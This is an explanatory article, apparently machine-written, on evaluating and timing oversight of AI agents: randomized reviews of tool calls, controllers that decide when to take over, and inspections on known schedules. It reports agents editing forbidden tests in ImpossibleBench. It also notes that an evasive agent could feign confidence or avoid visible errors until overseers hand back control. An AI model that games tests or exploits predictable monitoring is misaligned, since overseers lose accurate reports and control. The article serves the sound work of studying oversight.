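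Suppose each run contains one file edit and the overseer reviewed 10% of these edits at random. To estimate the results of reviewing them all, the overseer gives each reviewed run a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and every other run a weight of 0. In 1,000 runs, the about 100 reviewed runs then represent all 1,000. If only the review policy changes, the overseer doesn't need to know how likely the agent was to take any action, because the agent's probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator of each weight and cancel.

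Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out the assumptions behind such estimates. Applied to reviews, they are:

- A review means the same thing each time, and reviews in one run do not affect the outcome of another.
- The recorded outcome is the one that would follow from the recorded choices.
- Nothing missing from the record influenced both the decision to review and the outcome.
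- The data have coverage of every choice the new policy might make.

Reviewers often break the third assumption by choosing to review the runs that worry them. Those runs fail more often, so reviews can appear to cause failure. Rawat simulated a similar problem, based on a program in which counselors made more home visits to families in greater need. When the analysis ignored need, visits appeared harmful, and the resulting policy was to make none. That policy achieved 81% of the best possible result, while always visiting would have achieved 94%. Analyses that adjusted for the families' recorded needs led to policies that came close to the best result. An analyst cannot make this adjustment if the reason for a visit or review was not recorded.

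Coverage fails whenever the old policy followed a fixed rule, such as reviewing only database writes. Importance weights cannot recover the value of an action the policy never took, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes for agents that decide when to offer help.

The overseer can fill such gaps with new runs. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) presents a method for choosing a limited number of test runs, called probes, to add to old logs. For each pair of situation and action, the method divides the square of the pair's frequency under the new policy by its frequency in the combined data. The sum of these terms is 1 if the frequencies match exactly, and the upper bound on the estimate's squared error is proportional to this sum.

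Suppose a new policy would spend half its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the logs. The sum is then 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99, or about 25. If probes that stay entirely in the rare situation make up 10% of the combined data, the sum drops to about 2.6. Real probes are less efficient because an agent has to pass through other situations to reach the rare one. The method accounts for this, and in tests on simple games and recorded driving, it gave more accurate estimates than other ways of collecting data. But a probe is a real run, so it can do harm unless the overseer can run it in a safe copy of the environment.

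### Combining a simulator with weights

A doubly robust estimate combines importance weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, the estimate from each run is

q(new choice) + w · [Y − q(recorded choice)],

where *q* is the model's prediction and *Y* is the recorded outcome. The analyst averages this over all runs. The first term is the model's forecast, and the second corrects it wherever the new policy would have made the recorded choice.

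Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs with a review, the overseer reviews half of the runs at random, and the model predicts 70% for every run. The reviewed runs do 10 points better than predicted on average. They have a weight of 2 and make up half the data, so the correction adds 10 points and the estimate is 80%. If the model had correctly predicted 80%, the correction would average zero, even if the overseer had the review probability wrong. The estimate is wrong on average only if both the prediction and the review probability are wrong. For example, if the model predicted 70% and reviewers checked only a quarter of the runs, but the overseer still used a weight of 2, the estimate would be 75%.

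An overseer who sets the review probabilities knows them exactly, so even a badly misspecified simulator can safely supply the predictions. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) considers this use of a cost model trained in simulation. A poor model can make the result noisier than using the weights alone, but it does not bias the result and so does not lead the overseer to trust the wrong policy.

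Logs collected for other purposes may not record how likely the system was to choose each action. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had to estimate how likely their AI health coach had been to use a tool or give a detailed answer. They had 280 rated replies from seven users. Of four policies, always using a tool had the highest estimated value on average. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in themselves, it did worse than never using one, both in satisfaction and on an objective score. The study had only seven users in four groups, so this result is only a warning that a good average can hide harm to some users. The study also evaluated each reply separately, so it did not estimate how a policy would affect a whole conversation.

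### Why long runs are hard

Importance weights work well for one decision but badly for many. If a coin flip decided each of 10 reviews, only 1 run in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would match a given fixed policy throughout, and all other runs would have a weight of zero. Out of 2,280 runs, about two would count, each with a weight of 1,024, so the estimate would depend on how those two happened to turn out.

Rawat calculated how run length affects the variance of the weights in a small simulated problem. The variance was 2.8 with 4 decisions, 256 with 16, and 5.8 billion with 64. Estimating it from 100,000 simulated runs gave a lower figure for 64 decisions than for 32, even though the true variance increases with run length. The sample missed the runs with enormous weights because they were so rare. An analyst using real data could likewise think an estimate is precise because the runs that would change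 it substantially are missing.

The overseer can reduce the problem by randomizing less. If each of the 10 decisions follows a planned policy 90% of the time, 35% of runs match that policy throughout. But the data then contain less information about policies that differ greatly from the planned one.

The effect of replacing the agent itself is much harder to evaluate this way, because the agent's probabilities no longer cancel. The weight then depends on how likely the old and new models were to write each piece of text. Gonuguntla points out that the old model would almost never have produced most of the new model's actions.

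### A coin flip at every tool call

In *Knowing When to Intervene* (Stanford, November 2026), Sawarni, Xing and colleagues found a way to use all of the runs. They randomized whether each proposed tool call was reviewed, estimated the effects of single reviews, and then combined those effects to estimate the value of a policy.

The design comes from mobile health, where researchers call it a micro-randomized trial. In one trial that Rawat describes, an app chose at random, five times a day for 42 days, whether to suggest exercise to each of 44 inactive adults. Sending suggestions only at home or work appeared to add about 55 steps in the following half hour compared with sending none, but the uncertainty range included no effect. Even with many decisions per person, it can be hard to tell whether one overall policy works better than another.

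Sawarni and colleagues tested two agents, based on the small models GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. Whenever an agent proposed a tool call, they flipped a coin to choose whether to run it directly or first send it to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, for review. Luna could approve the call, replace it, or have the agent respond to the user instead. If an agent proposed several calls at once, one flip covered them all.

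The researchers estimated three quantities for each type of call.

- **The effect of one review when later reviews are random.** This is the difference in outcomes between runs with and without a review at that point, when coin flips decide all later reviews.
- **The effect of one review when there are none later.** This measures the value of a review that the agent cannot rely on others to follow up.
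- **The gain from a whole policy.** This compares a rule such as "review every order cancellation" with never reviewing.

An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a run contains two tool calls and succeeds 60% of the time without review. Reviewing either call raises this to 80%, and reviewing both raises it no further. If a coin flip decides whether the second call is reviewed, reviewing the first raises success from 70% to 80%, a gain of 10 points. If the second call is never reviewed, the gain is 20 points, from 60% to 80%. Reviewing both calls also gains 20 points, not 40, so an overseer can't find a policy's value by adding up the effects of single reviews.

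Estimating all three quantities requires the assumptions that Rawat lists. The coin flips guarantee that no hidden factor influenced which calls the reviewer saw, and they provide coverage because both choices were possible at every call. The researchers still have to assume that runs do not affect one another. Estimating the effect of one review with random later reviews requires no further assumptions. The doubly robust estimate of that effect does not rely on a correct model of the agent, because the review probability is known to be one half.

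The other two quantities involve sequences of reviews that few runs followed. To estimate them, Sawarni and colleagues assume that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call had failed. For the customer-service test, they used 24 features and fitted separate weights for four stages of a run. The method first estimates the effect of reviews in the last stage and adjusts the outcomes to what they would have been under the policy of interest. It then does the same for each earlier stage in turn, working backward.

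A policy's value is the average over all runs of

Y + Σ (π − A) · b.

The sum covers every tool call in the run. *A* is 1 if the call went to review, π is 1 if the new policy would have sent it to review, and *b* is the estimated effect of that review when all later reviews follow the new policy. The formula adds *b* if the new policy would have reviewed a call that went unreviewed because of the coin flip, and subtracts *b* if the coin flip led to a review that the new policy would have skipped.

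In the example with two calls, only a quarter of the runs match the policy of reviewing both, but the formula adjusts every run to give the correct average of 80%. This adjustment depends on accurate values of *b*. If the chosen features leave out something important, such as whether the agent sounds overconfident, the estimates can be wrong and the uncertainty ranges too narrow. More runs would not correct this. The method therefore replaces a simulator of the agent with a simpler model that can also be misspecified.

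### What the reviews achieved

The first test was τ-bench Retail, where an agent handles orders for simulated customers under a store's rules. Each agent made 2,280 runs. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls helped on average, both for lookups and for changes to the database. The ranges for the effect of reviewing order cancellations and item changes were entirely above zero, but the range for payment changes included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details helped. An overseer who saw only the average might have stopped reviewing lookups altogether.

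ToolSandbox, the second test, simulates a phone with contacts, messages and reminders, and scores how closely an agent meets each task's requirements. Each agent made 3,096 runs. When GPT-5 nano used tools for times and calculations, a review raised its score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% range −0.2 to 3.8). Among these tools, reviewing the one that turns a date and time into a timestamp added 6.9 points (range 1.2 to 12.6).

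The timestamp result may be partly luck. Sawarni and colleagues examined 33 tools and 49 groups of calls, and did not widen the ranges to account for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect in any of the 49 groups, we would expect two or three of the ranges to exclude zero. Choosing the tool with the largest estimate also tends to overstate its effect, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The researchers recommend using these results to choose targets for a separate trial with comparisons fixed in advance.

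The third test measured rule violations instead of success. It used ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark that includes tasks with contradictory tests. A coin flip decided whether an agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash received a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbid. The note encouraging edits raised the share of runs with a violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when only one attempt was left. The ranges for these two effects overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain, but an overseer with few reviews might start by watching agents that are running out of attempts.

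### Checking against direct simulation

Sawarni and colleagues checked their estimates of whole policies by running nine policies directly with GPT-5 nano on τ-bench Retail. Each policy reviewed only one type of call. They made 456 new runs per policy, or 4,104 in all, and compared the results with the estimates from the original 2,280 randomized runs.

Both methods showed a gain over never reviewing for all nine policies, and their 95% ranges overlapped every time. The direct estimate fell inside the range from the randomized runs for eight of the nine. This supports using one set of randomized runs instead of a separate experiment for each policy. But wide ranges overlap easily, so the check could have missed moderate errors. It also covered only simple policies, not ones that react to earlier failures or a rising suspicion score.

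Both sets of runs also used the same benchmark, simulated customers and reviewing model, so the check tested the statistics but not whether the results would hold with real customers. Sawarni and colleagues add that their agents were fairly weak and that reviews may help stronger agents less.

In real use, the overseer would also need to know the outcome of every run, including runs nobody reviewed. A benchmark checks outcomes automatically, but a company might have to wait for complaints or audit a sample of finished runs, and it would count harmful runs as successes if nobody noticed the harm.

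Randomizing reviews with a fair coin leaves about half of all dangerous calls unchecked. An overseer could instead always review the most dangerous calls and randomize only the others. The overseer could not then learn from the data what happens when the most dangerous calls go unreviewed, but no acceptable policy would leave them unreviewed.

### Newer estimators for language models

When the agent changes, one alternative to weights is a learned world model, which predicts what the agent would see after each action. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained such models on one agent's recorded runs to forecast how other agents would perform. The new agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation and a reward, and the two alternate until the model predicts that the task is over. The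 new agent's estimated performance is its average total reward over many simulated runs.

The tests covered tasks such as online shopping and answering questions. The agents compared were versions of an agent with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, so that their quality varied. The world model's ranking of these versions had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Importance weighting averaged −0.61 and a doubly robust method −0.15. The old and new agents gave such different probabilities to the same text that the importance weights spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude.

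Ranking an agent against partly random versions of itself is easier than comparing two competent agents. Most of the rankings also included only five versions, so the figures are uncertain. In the least successful test, the correlation was 0.67, with a range from −0.91 to 1. The method assumes that the model can learn enough from the recorded runs about the situations the new agent will reach, and its errors can still build up from step to step. Liu and colleagues tested whether the method ranked agents correctly, not whether its reward estimates were accurate. An overseer who wants to know how many harms a policy will miss also needs accurate estimates.

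*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares the meanings of answers instead of using text probabilities. It estimates how highly people would rate a new model's answers when they have rated only an older model's. An AI judge scores both sets of answers. The method then calculates the difference between the human ratings and the judge's scores for the old answers, giving more weight to those closer in meaning to the new ones, and uses this weighted difference to correct the judge's average score for the new model.

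In one test, the method estimated how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other chatbots. Its average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for a doubly robust method and 41.4 for importance weighting. The test treated the models' probabilities as unknown, as they commonly are, so the other two methods had to estimate their weights.

The method requires old answers that are close in meaning to the new ones, and it assumes the judge makes similar errors on similar answers. That assumption is risky for oversight because a command that deletes a test database may look almost the same as one that deletes the production database, and a judge might be right about the first and badly wrong about the second. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about standard measures of meaning, which can rate two observations as similar even if one contains a "not" that changes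 what happens next. Xiang and colleagues' method also covers only single answers, so it can't yet evaluate an agent's whole run.

### Rare harms and learned behavior

All of these methods reveal little about rare harms. In ToolSandbox, the estimates for rarely used tools were so uncertain that a review might have helped or hurt considerably. Suppose an agent does severe harm in one of every 10,000 runs unless a reviewer checks a particular call. If a coin flip decides whether that review happens, about 1,140 of 2,280 runs go without it, and the chance that any of them contains the harm is only 11%. Seeing no harm in those 1,140 runs would still be consistent with a harm rate as high as one in 380. To expect even 10 cases of harm without a review, the overseer would need 200,000 runs and would have to let those harms happen.

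If a harm is too rare to appear in the data, weighting can't help, because it only multiplies harms that were recorded. An overseer can instead measure a more common problem, such as attempts to get around a restriction, but this helps only if the reviews that prevent the common problem also prevent the rare one.

The other limit is that randomized reviews don't show how an agent acts after it learns which actions reviewers always check. The Stanford design captures how an agent reacts to a review within the same run, but each run starts fresh, and coin flips give the agent no pattern to learn. An agent that remembers earlier tasks, or that developers train further on runs with reviews, could learn such a pattern. In the running example, data from a random 20% review would not show the harmful actions moving to the edits after the agent had learned that reviewers check every write.

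To measure this, an overseer would have to keep each policy in place long enough for agents to learn it. The overseer could randomly assign whole groups of agents to different policies, with no shared memory between groups, and compare the groups after several weeks. Each group would then count as one independent observation, however many tool calls its agents made. If 20 groups made a million calls and were split evenly between two policies, the overseer would have only 10 observations per policy.

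## Deciding when to take over from an agent

An overseer has to keep deciding whether to let an agent continue, take over from it or stop it. The right decision depends on intervention value, which is the expected result if the overseer intervenes minus the expected result if the overseer does not. A common method is instead to estimate failure risk, the probability that the agent will fail if it continues, and intervene when that risk passes a threshold. A model can therefore predict failure accurately and still lead to bad decisions about when to intervene.

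Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1, stopping is worth 0, and handing the task to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Two agents, A and B, each have an 82% risk of failure, so letting either one continue is worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 on average. The stronger model would succeed 90% of the time if it took over from A, but only 10% of the time if it took over from B, which has made a mistake that is hard to undo.

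| | Continue | Hand over | Stop | Value of handing over instead of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Agent B | −0.64 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.21 |

The overseer should hand over A's task and stop B. No threshold on failure risk can lead to both decisions, because A and B have the same risk of failure.

When the only alternative to continuing is to stop, an overseer can decide from the failure risk alone, because it only needs to know whether continuing is worthwhile. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes several systems that end unpromising runs early to save computation. One of them, FailFast–RestartSmart, cut the text its agents processed by 14.6% to 20.4%, while wrongly flagging 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

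### Accurate predictions, harmful interventions

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic, a small model that reads an agent's steps and predicts failure. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On questions that each require several facts, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least harmful version of this intervention. Under the version that was least harmful for each of the other two agents, one lost 2.3 points and the other lost nothing.

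An intervention rescues some runs and derails others. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without interventions, *r* the share of failing runs that the interventions rescue, and *d* the share of successful runs that they derail. The change in the success rate is

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 tasks before deploying the critic. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued 12% of its failing runs and derailed 56% of its successful ones. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, so the critic should have helped slightly. In the full test, the best of four versions raised the success rate by 2.8 points. With the same *r* and *d*, the success rate of an agent that failed half the time would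 have fallen by 22 points. The pilot's estimate of *d* is rough, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks.

### What failure scores pick up

An agent can fail because the task is hard, the model is weak, or this particular run went badly. The best response is to stop or ask a person in the first case, switch to a stronger model in the second, and try again in the third. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tests whether failure predictors can distinguish these causes, using 3,492 recorded runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified.

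The first score used no information from the run, only the number of other models that had failed the same task. Given a failed run and a successful one, it ranked the failed run as riskier 92% of the time. Predictors that used the run itself did so only 62% to 63% of the time. Adding them to a score that already included the task's difficulty and the model's overall ability brought no measurable improvement. These predictors were fairly simple and were not given the task description, so better ones might find more.

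A predictor that mainly recognizes hard tasks raises alarms where retrying is least useful. In an example from the study, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Then 90% of its failures are on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. The predictor misses the other failures, which are bad runs on easy tasks, though a retry would fix 90% of them.

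Bad runs seem to be common. When two older models repeated the same tasks, chance differences between runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. But predictors have had little success finding bad runs. Shi and Assunção note that restarting the runs flagged by FailFast–RestartSmart raised the success rate by only 0.2 points, although flagging them saved much computation.

### Trying every action from the same point

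Gonuguntla used forked runs to test switches between models. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang and colleagues use them to train a controller to decide when to take over. Their method is called prefix branching, where a prefix is the part of a run before a decision.

1. Record a run and choose some decision points in it.
2. Rebuild the situation at each point by replaying the recorded actions, and discard the copy if anything differs from the original run.
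3. From that point, carry out every available action separately: let the agent continue, hand the task over, or stop.
4. Score the results and train a controller to predict them from what was visible at the decision point.

The controller needs no branching once it is in use. It looks at the run so far and chooses one action.

The main test used ALFWorld, with two small language models as the agents and the simulation's built-in planner as the expert that could take over. The payoffs were the same as in the example above, minus 0.01 for each step. Zhang and colleagues measured regret against the best branch from each point. To isolate the effect of the training label, they kept the inputs, learning method and threshold-setting procedure the same and changed only what the model learned to predict. The version in the last row of the table needed a different decision rule because it makes two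 predictions.

| What the model learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| The result of continuing | 0.451 |
| The result of handing over minus the result of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
| The result of handing over | 0.094 |
| The results of handing over and of continuing, separately | 0.069 |

Using the result of handing over as the label, instead of failure, reduced regret by more than 80%. The improvement was similar on a second set of decision points, mostly in the middle of runs, where regret fell from 0.295 to 0.098.

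The intervention value (third row) did not perform best, because the controller could also stop the agent. If continuing is worth −1 and handing over −0.8, the intervention value is positive, but stopping is better than both. With more than two actions, the controller needs an estimate of each one's value. Predicting only the result of handing over worked well here, probably because the agent was usually failing too when the expert could not succeed.

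That shortcut did not work with a less capable expert, which took only two steps before stopping. The model trained on the result of handing over had a regret of 0.316, compared with 0.232 for the model trained on failure. The model that predicted both results still did best, at 0.106. Each figure comes from only six small sets of runs, but they suggest that an overseer should train on the results of every action, especially if the intervention is unreliable.

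Branching takes about twice as much time as recording only what happens when the agent continues, but an overseer may not need every branch. In a separate test with four actions, running only the quarter of the extra branches where the model's predictions were most uncertain kept 92% of the improvement.

### Why recalibration does not help

A failure score is calibrated if the agent fails in 80% of the situations scored at 80%, and likewise for other values. Recalibration usually makes scores more accurate by applying a strictly increasing function to them, so the situations stay in the same order. Any threshold on the new score therefore selects the same situations as some threshold on the old one.

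Suppose handing over is best in situations with scores of 0.75 and 0.95, and stopping is best in one with a score of 0.85. Recalibration might change the scores to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, but the situation where stopping is best would still be in the middle, so no single threshold could separate it from the other two.

The situations in ALFWorld were mixed in this way. Among those with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and stopping was best in 48%, and both kinds occurred across the same range of scores. Zhang and colleagues also recalibrated the agents' stated confidence, which cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. The regret stayed at 0.318 even after they chose new thresholds.

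Calibration does matter to an overseer who calculates a threshold from the value of each outcome instead of searching for one. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −0.5, and a check always produces the correct answer but subtracts 0.1. If the agent's failure risk is *p*, accepting its answer is worth 1 − 1.5*p* and checking is worth 0.9, so the overseer should check whenever *p* is above 1/15. A score that understates the risk would lead to too few checks. The overseer can decide from failure risk alone here only because the check always works.

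### A live test and weaker interventions

Zhang and colleagues then tested their controllers on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with the model GPT-5.4 taking over instead of the built-in planner.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed | Tasks stopped | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Intervene when failure risk is high | 48% | 37% | 27% | −0.15 |
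| Controller trained on branches | 35% | 45% | 28% | 0.02 |

The controller trained on branches handed over fewer tasks than the failure-risk policy and completed more. But its average result was only 0.03 better than stopping every task at the first decision, because a failure lowers the result as much as a success raises it. The two controllers also differed in more than their training labels, so the live test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

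The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. Compared with intervening based on failure risk, the controller reduced regret by 0.396 in ALFWorld, 0.076 in simulated science experiments, 0.029 on math problems, and 0.019 on questions that require several facts, though the range for the last figure included zero. On the math problems and the questions, the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this check with one that was always right, the gain on the math problems rose from 0.028 to 0.127, while the gain on the questions barely changed. This suggests that better timing had helped little on the math problems mainly because the check was weak.

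### Explaining failures and preventing them

A company might choose its supervising model by testing how well it explains failures after they happen. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether that ability carries over to live supervision. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records in a simulated online shop. A supervisor could replace one action in a run. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that action, carried out the replacement, and let the same agent finish the task five times.

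They also ran a placebo, which restarted the agent at the same point with its original action, again five times. The supervisor's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. Without the placebo, supervisors would get credit for recoveries they did not cause. Canale and Soulis used only failures that the agents tended to repeat, yet when these runs were restarted at a random step with no change, they succeeded 27.7% of the time.

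In one run, an agent issued refunds for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Several supervisors rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once out of five under the placebo, for a score of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund, and scored −60 points because the agent then failed every time, compared with three successes out of five under the placebo.

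In the review after the fact, a model received the whole run and the information that it had failed. In live supervision, it received the run only up to each irreversible action, such as a refund, and had to decide whether to step in without information about the outcome. The live test used 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. Four models did both jobs on the 62 failing runs.

| Model | Score after the fact | Score live | Difference |
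|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the difference for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant, with a 95% range from 5 to 23 points. Sol caught the failing runs, stepping in on all 62 of them and on only three of the 25 successful ones. But it stepped in early, on average less than a third of the way through the run. In 81% of the failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the action the agent was about to take. The other supervisors did this 41% to 48% of the time. After an early reminder, the agent still had most of the task ahead of it and could make the same mistake later.

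The samples are too small to rank the supervisors reliably. Thirteen models reviewed the failures after the fact, and none of the 78 differences between pairs of them was significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. In the live test of five supervisors, three of the ten differences remained significant. One agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. Only one of four models showed a clear gap between explaining failures and preventing them, so the result is a good reason to test supervisors live, but it doesn't establish that the two skills are generally separate.

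### When errors come in clusters

An overseer who takes over also has to decide when to give control back. The right time depends partly on whether one error makes others more likely, as when an agent misreads a test result and then edits the wrong file. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem and used reinforcement learning to find a good policy in that model.

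In the model, each error raises the rate of later errors for a while, and human checking reduces that increase. Without recent errors, the agent makes 0.6 errors per unit of time. One error raises the rate to about 1.1, and if no others follow, the rate falls to about 0.7 after one unit of time. If a person is in control and checks at 90% of full effort, the same error raises the rate only to 0.65. Human control carries a larger penalty than letting the agent work alone, and each switch between the two adds a further penalty.

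In a sample run, the policy became more likely to take control after the agent made errors. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and became more likely to hand the task back to the agent. The person's time in control depended heavily on how strongly errors clustered. The middle column of this table comes from the model's equations, assuming no checking and unlimited time.

| Strength of clustering | Further errors set off by each error | Time under human control |
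|---|---|---|
| Half the standard value | 0.33 | 0.9% |
| Standard value | 1 | 46.4% |
| 1.5 times the standard value | 3 | 73.6% |

The last column is for runs that began with the agent in control. Cutting the cost of human control by 25% raised the share of time the person was in control from 46.4% to 76.0%, and raising the cost by 25% lowered that share to 13.7%. With a higher switching fee, whoever started in control kept it for more of the time. Doubling the fee reduced human control from 46% to 43% of the time when the agent started, but raised it from 58% to 82% when the person started.

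Yan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each setting, so these figures show how the recommended plan changes, not how much an overseer would lose by planning for the wrong setting. Still, an overseer who underestimated clustering by half could end up with a plan that rarely uses human control when it should use it almost half the time.

There is some evidence that real errors cluster. In recorded coding sessions, a model that took account of earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not. But the test sessions contained only 52 errors, 23 of which followed another error in the same session, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

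Errors can also cluster because some tasks are hard, even if no error causes another. This difference matters most when deciding whether to hand back control. The danger fades during a quiet period under human control if earlier errors cause later ones, but if the task is hard, errors may return as soon as the agent does, however long that period lasted. A second dataset somewhat supports the causal explanation, because earlier failures still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for the model and the scenario. A more direct test would be to restore a run to the point just before an error, correct the error, and see whether the later ones disappear.

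### Outside the test environment

Such experiments require an environment that the overseer can restore exactly, which is rarely possible outside tests. An overseer who cannot restore the environment can randomize reviews instead, as in the Stanford experiment.

The agents in these studies also make honest mistakes and have nothing to gain from avoiding the overseer. Zhang and colleagues' controller uses the agent's stated confidence as one of its inputs. An agent trying to avoid oversight could claim to be confident, and branches recorded from honest agents would not prepare the controller for this. Under the policy Yan and colleagues found, such an agent would only need to avoid visible errors until the person handed back control.

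## Inspections that follow a known schedule

An agent makes honest mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, but people who gain from breaking a rule have a reason to find out when inspectors will come. Three field studies measured how much difference this makes, looking at air pollution in the United States, drunk driving in India and illegal fish sales in Chile. In each case, the researchers had a measure of behavior that didn't depend on the inspectors, so they could see what happened when nobody was inspecting.

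### Cleaner air on monitored days

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in their air below national limits. Daily measurement is expensive, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure on only one day in six. It publishes a calendar of those days before each year begins. The agency estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement.

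*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to check the air on the other five days. The satellite passes over every site each morning, whether or not the monitor is running. Pollution near 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference similar to that between weekdays and weekends.

Few other things follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no gap around sites that measure every day, or around sites that follow the six-day calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. When sites on the schedule shut down, the gap around them closed because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. This suggests polluters had been cutting back on those days and not just moving their emissions to other days.

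The gap was larger when a county was at greater risk of breaking the limits, which brings stricter rules for its factories and can lose it federal highway money. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was none when the air had been far cleaner than required. Local governments may have contributed a little to the gap by issuing public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, but Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

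If particles near the ground vary as the satellite measure does, the true average is about 1.3% above what the monitor records at a typical site, and almost 6% above it in a county that has just been over the limit. More years of readings on the same schedule would make the recorded average more precise but no more accurate. Measuring more often might help, since the gap was below 0.3% and not significant at sites that measured one day in three. However, the EPA tends to choose that schedule for more polluted places, so the two groups of sites also differ in other ways. The gap has persisted since the study. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that the agency's inspector general found worse air during offline periods at nearly 36% of the sites that run intermittently. Some sites would show such a difference by chance, so this share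 is weaker evidence of a response to the schedule than Zou's averages.

### Fixed and unpredictable checks

All the sites with a gap had a public schedule, so Zou's study can't show what would have happened with surprise measurements. Two randomized trials compared predictable and unpredictable checks.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where checks for drunk driving had been extremely rare. The trial covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. At 75 of them, the police were to hold every checkpoint on the road where the local chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers, on the best day of the week. At another 72, checkpoints rotated at random among the three most promising roads, on random days. The remaining 76 stations ran no campaign. Campaigns lasted one to three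 months, with one to three checkpoints a week.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied a Chilean ban on selling hake, an overfished species, during its September breeding season. The trial covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets on set days of the week. In September 2015, government inspectors visited 39 circuits on a regular schedule and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random, and they did not visit the other 23. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Trained surveyors posing as shoppers made about 900 visits to see whether they could buy hake.

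| Change relative to places without checks | Predictable checks | Unpredictable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Night road accidents, Rajasthan | −8% | −35% |
| Night road deaths, Rajasthan | −22% | −36% |
| Stalls where hake was for sale, Chile | −6 points | −19 points |

Predictable checks had no statistically significant effects. Unpredictable checks significantly reduced accidents and hake sales, and did so significantly more than predictable ones. The evidence on road deaths is weaker, because deaths were rarer and the two kinds of checkpoint did not differ significantly. The abstract of the Rajasthan study gives smaller reductions, 17% for accidents and 25% for deaths, but these are averages over both kinds of checkpoint.

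The Chilean trial is the cleaner test of predictability, because the researchers changed the timing of visits but not the number per week. In Rajasthan, the rotating checkpoints were less predictable and also covered three roads instead of one, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also varied how often inspectors came. One visit a week reduced hake sales by 16 points, and two visits reduced them by only 7. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28), but they may be right that it arose because vendors who met inspectors more often learned faster how inspections worked.

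### What the inspectors saw

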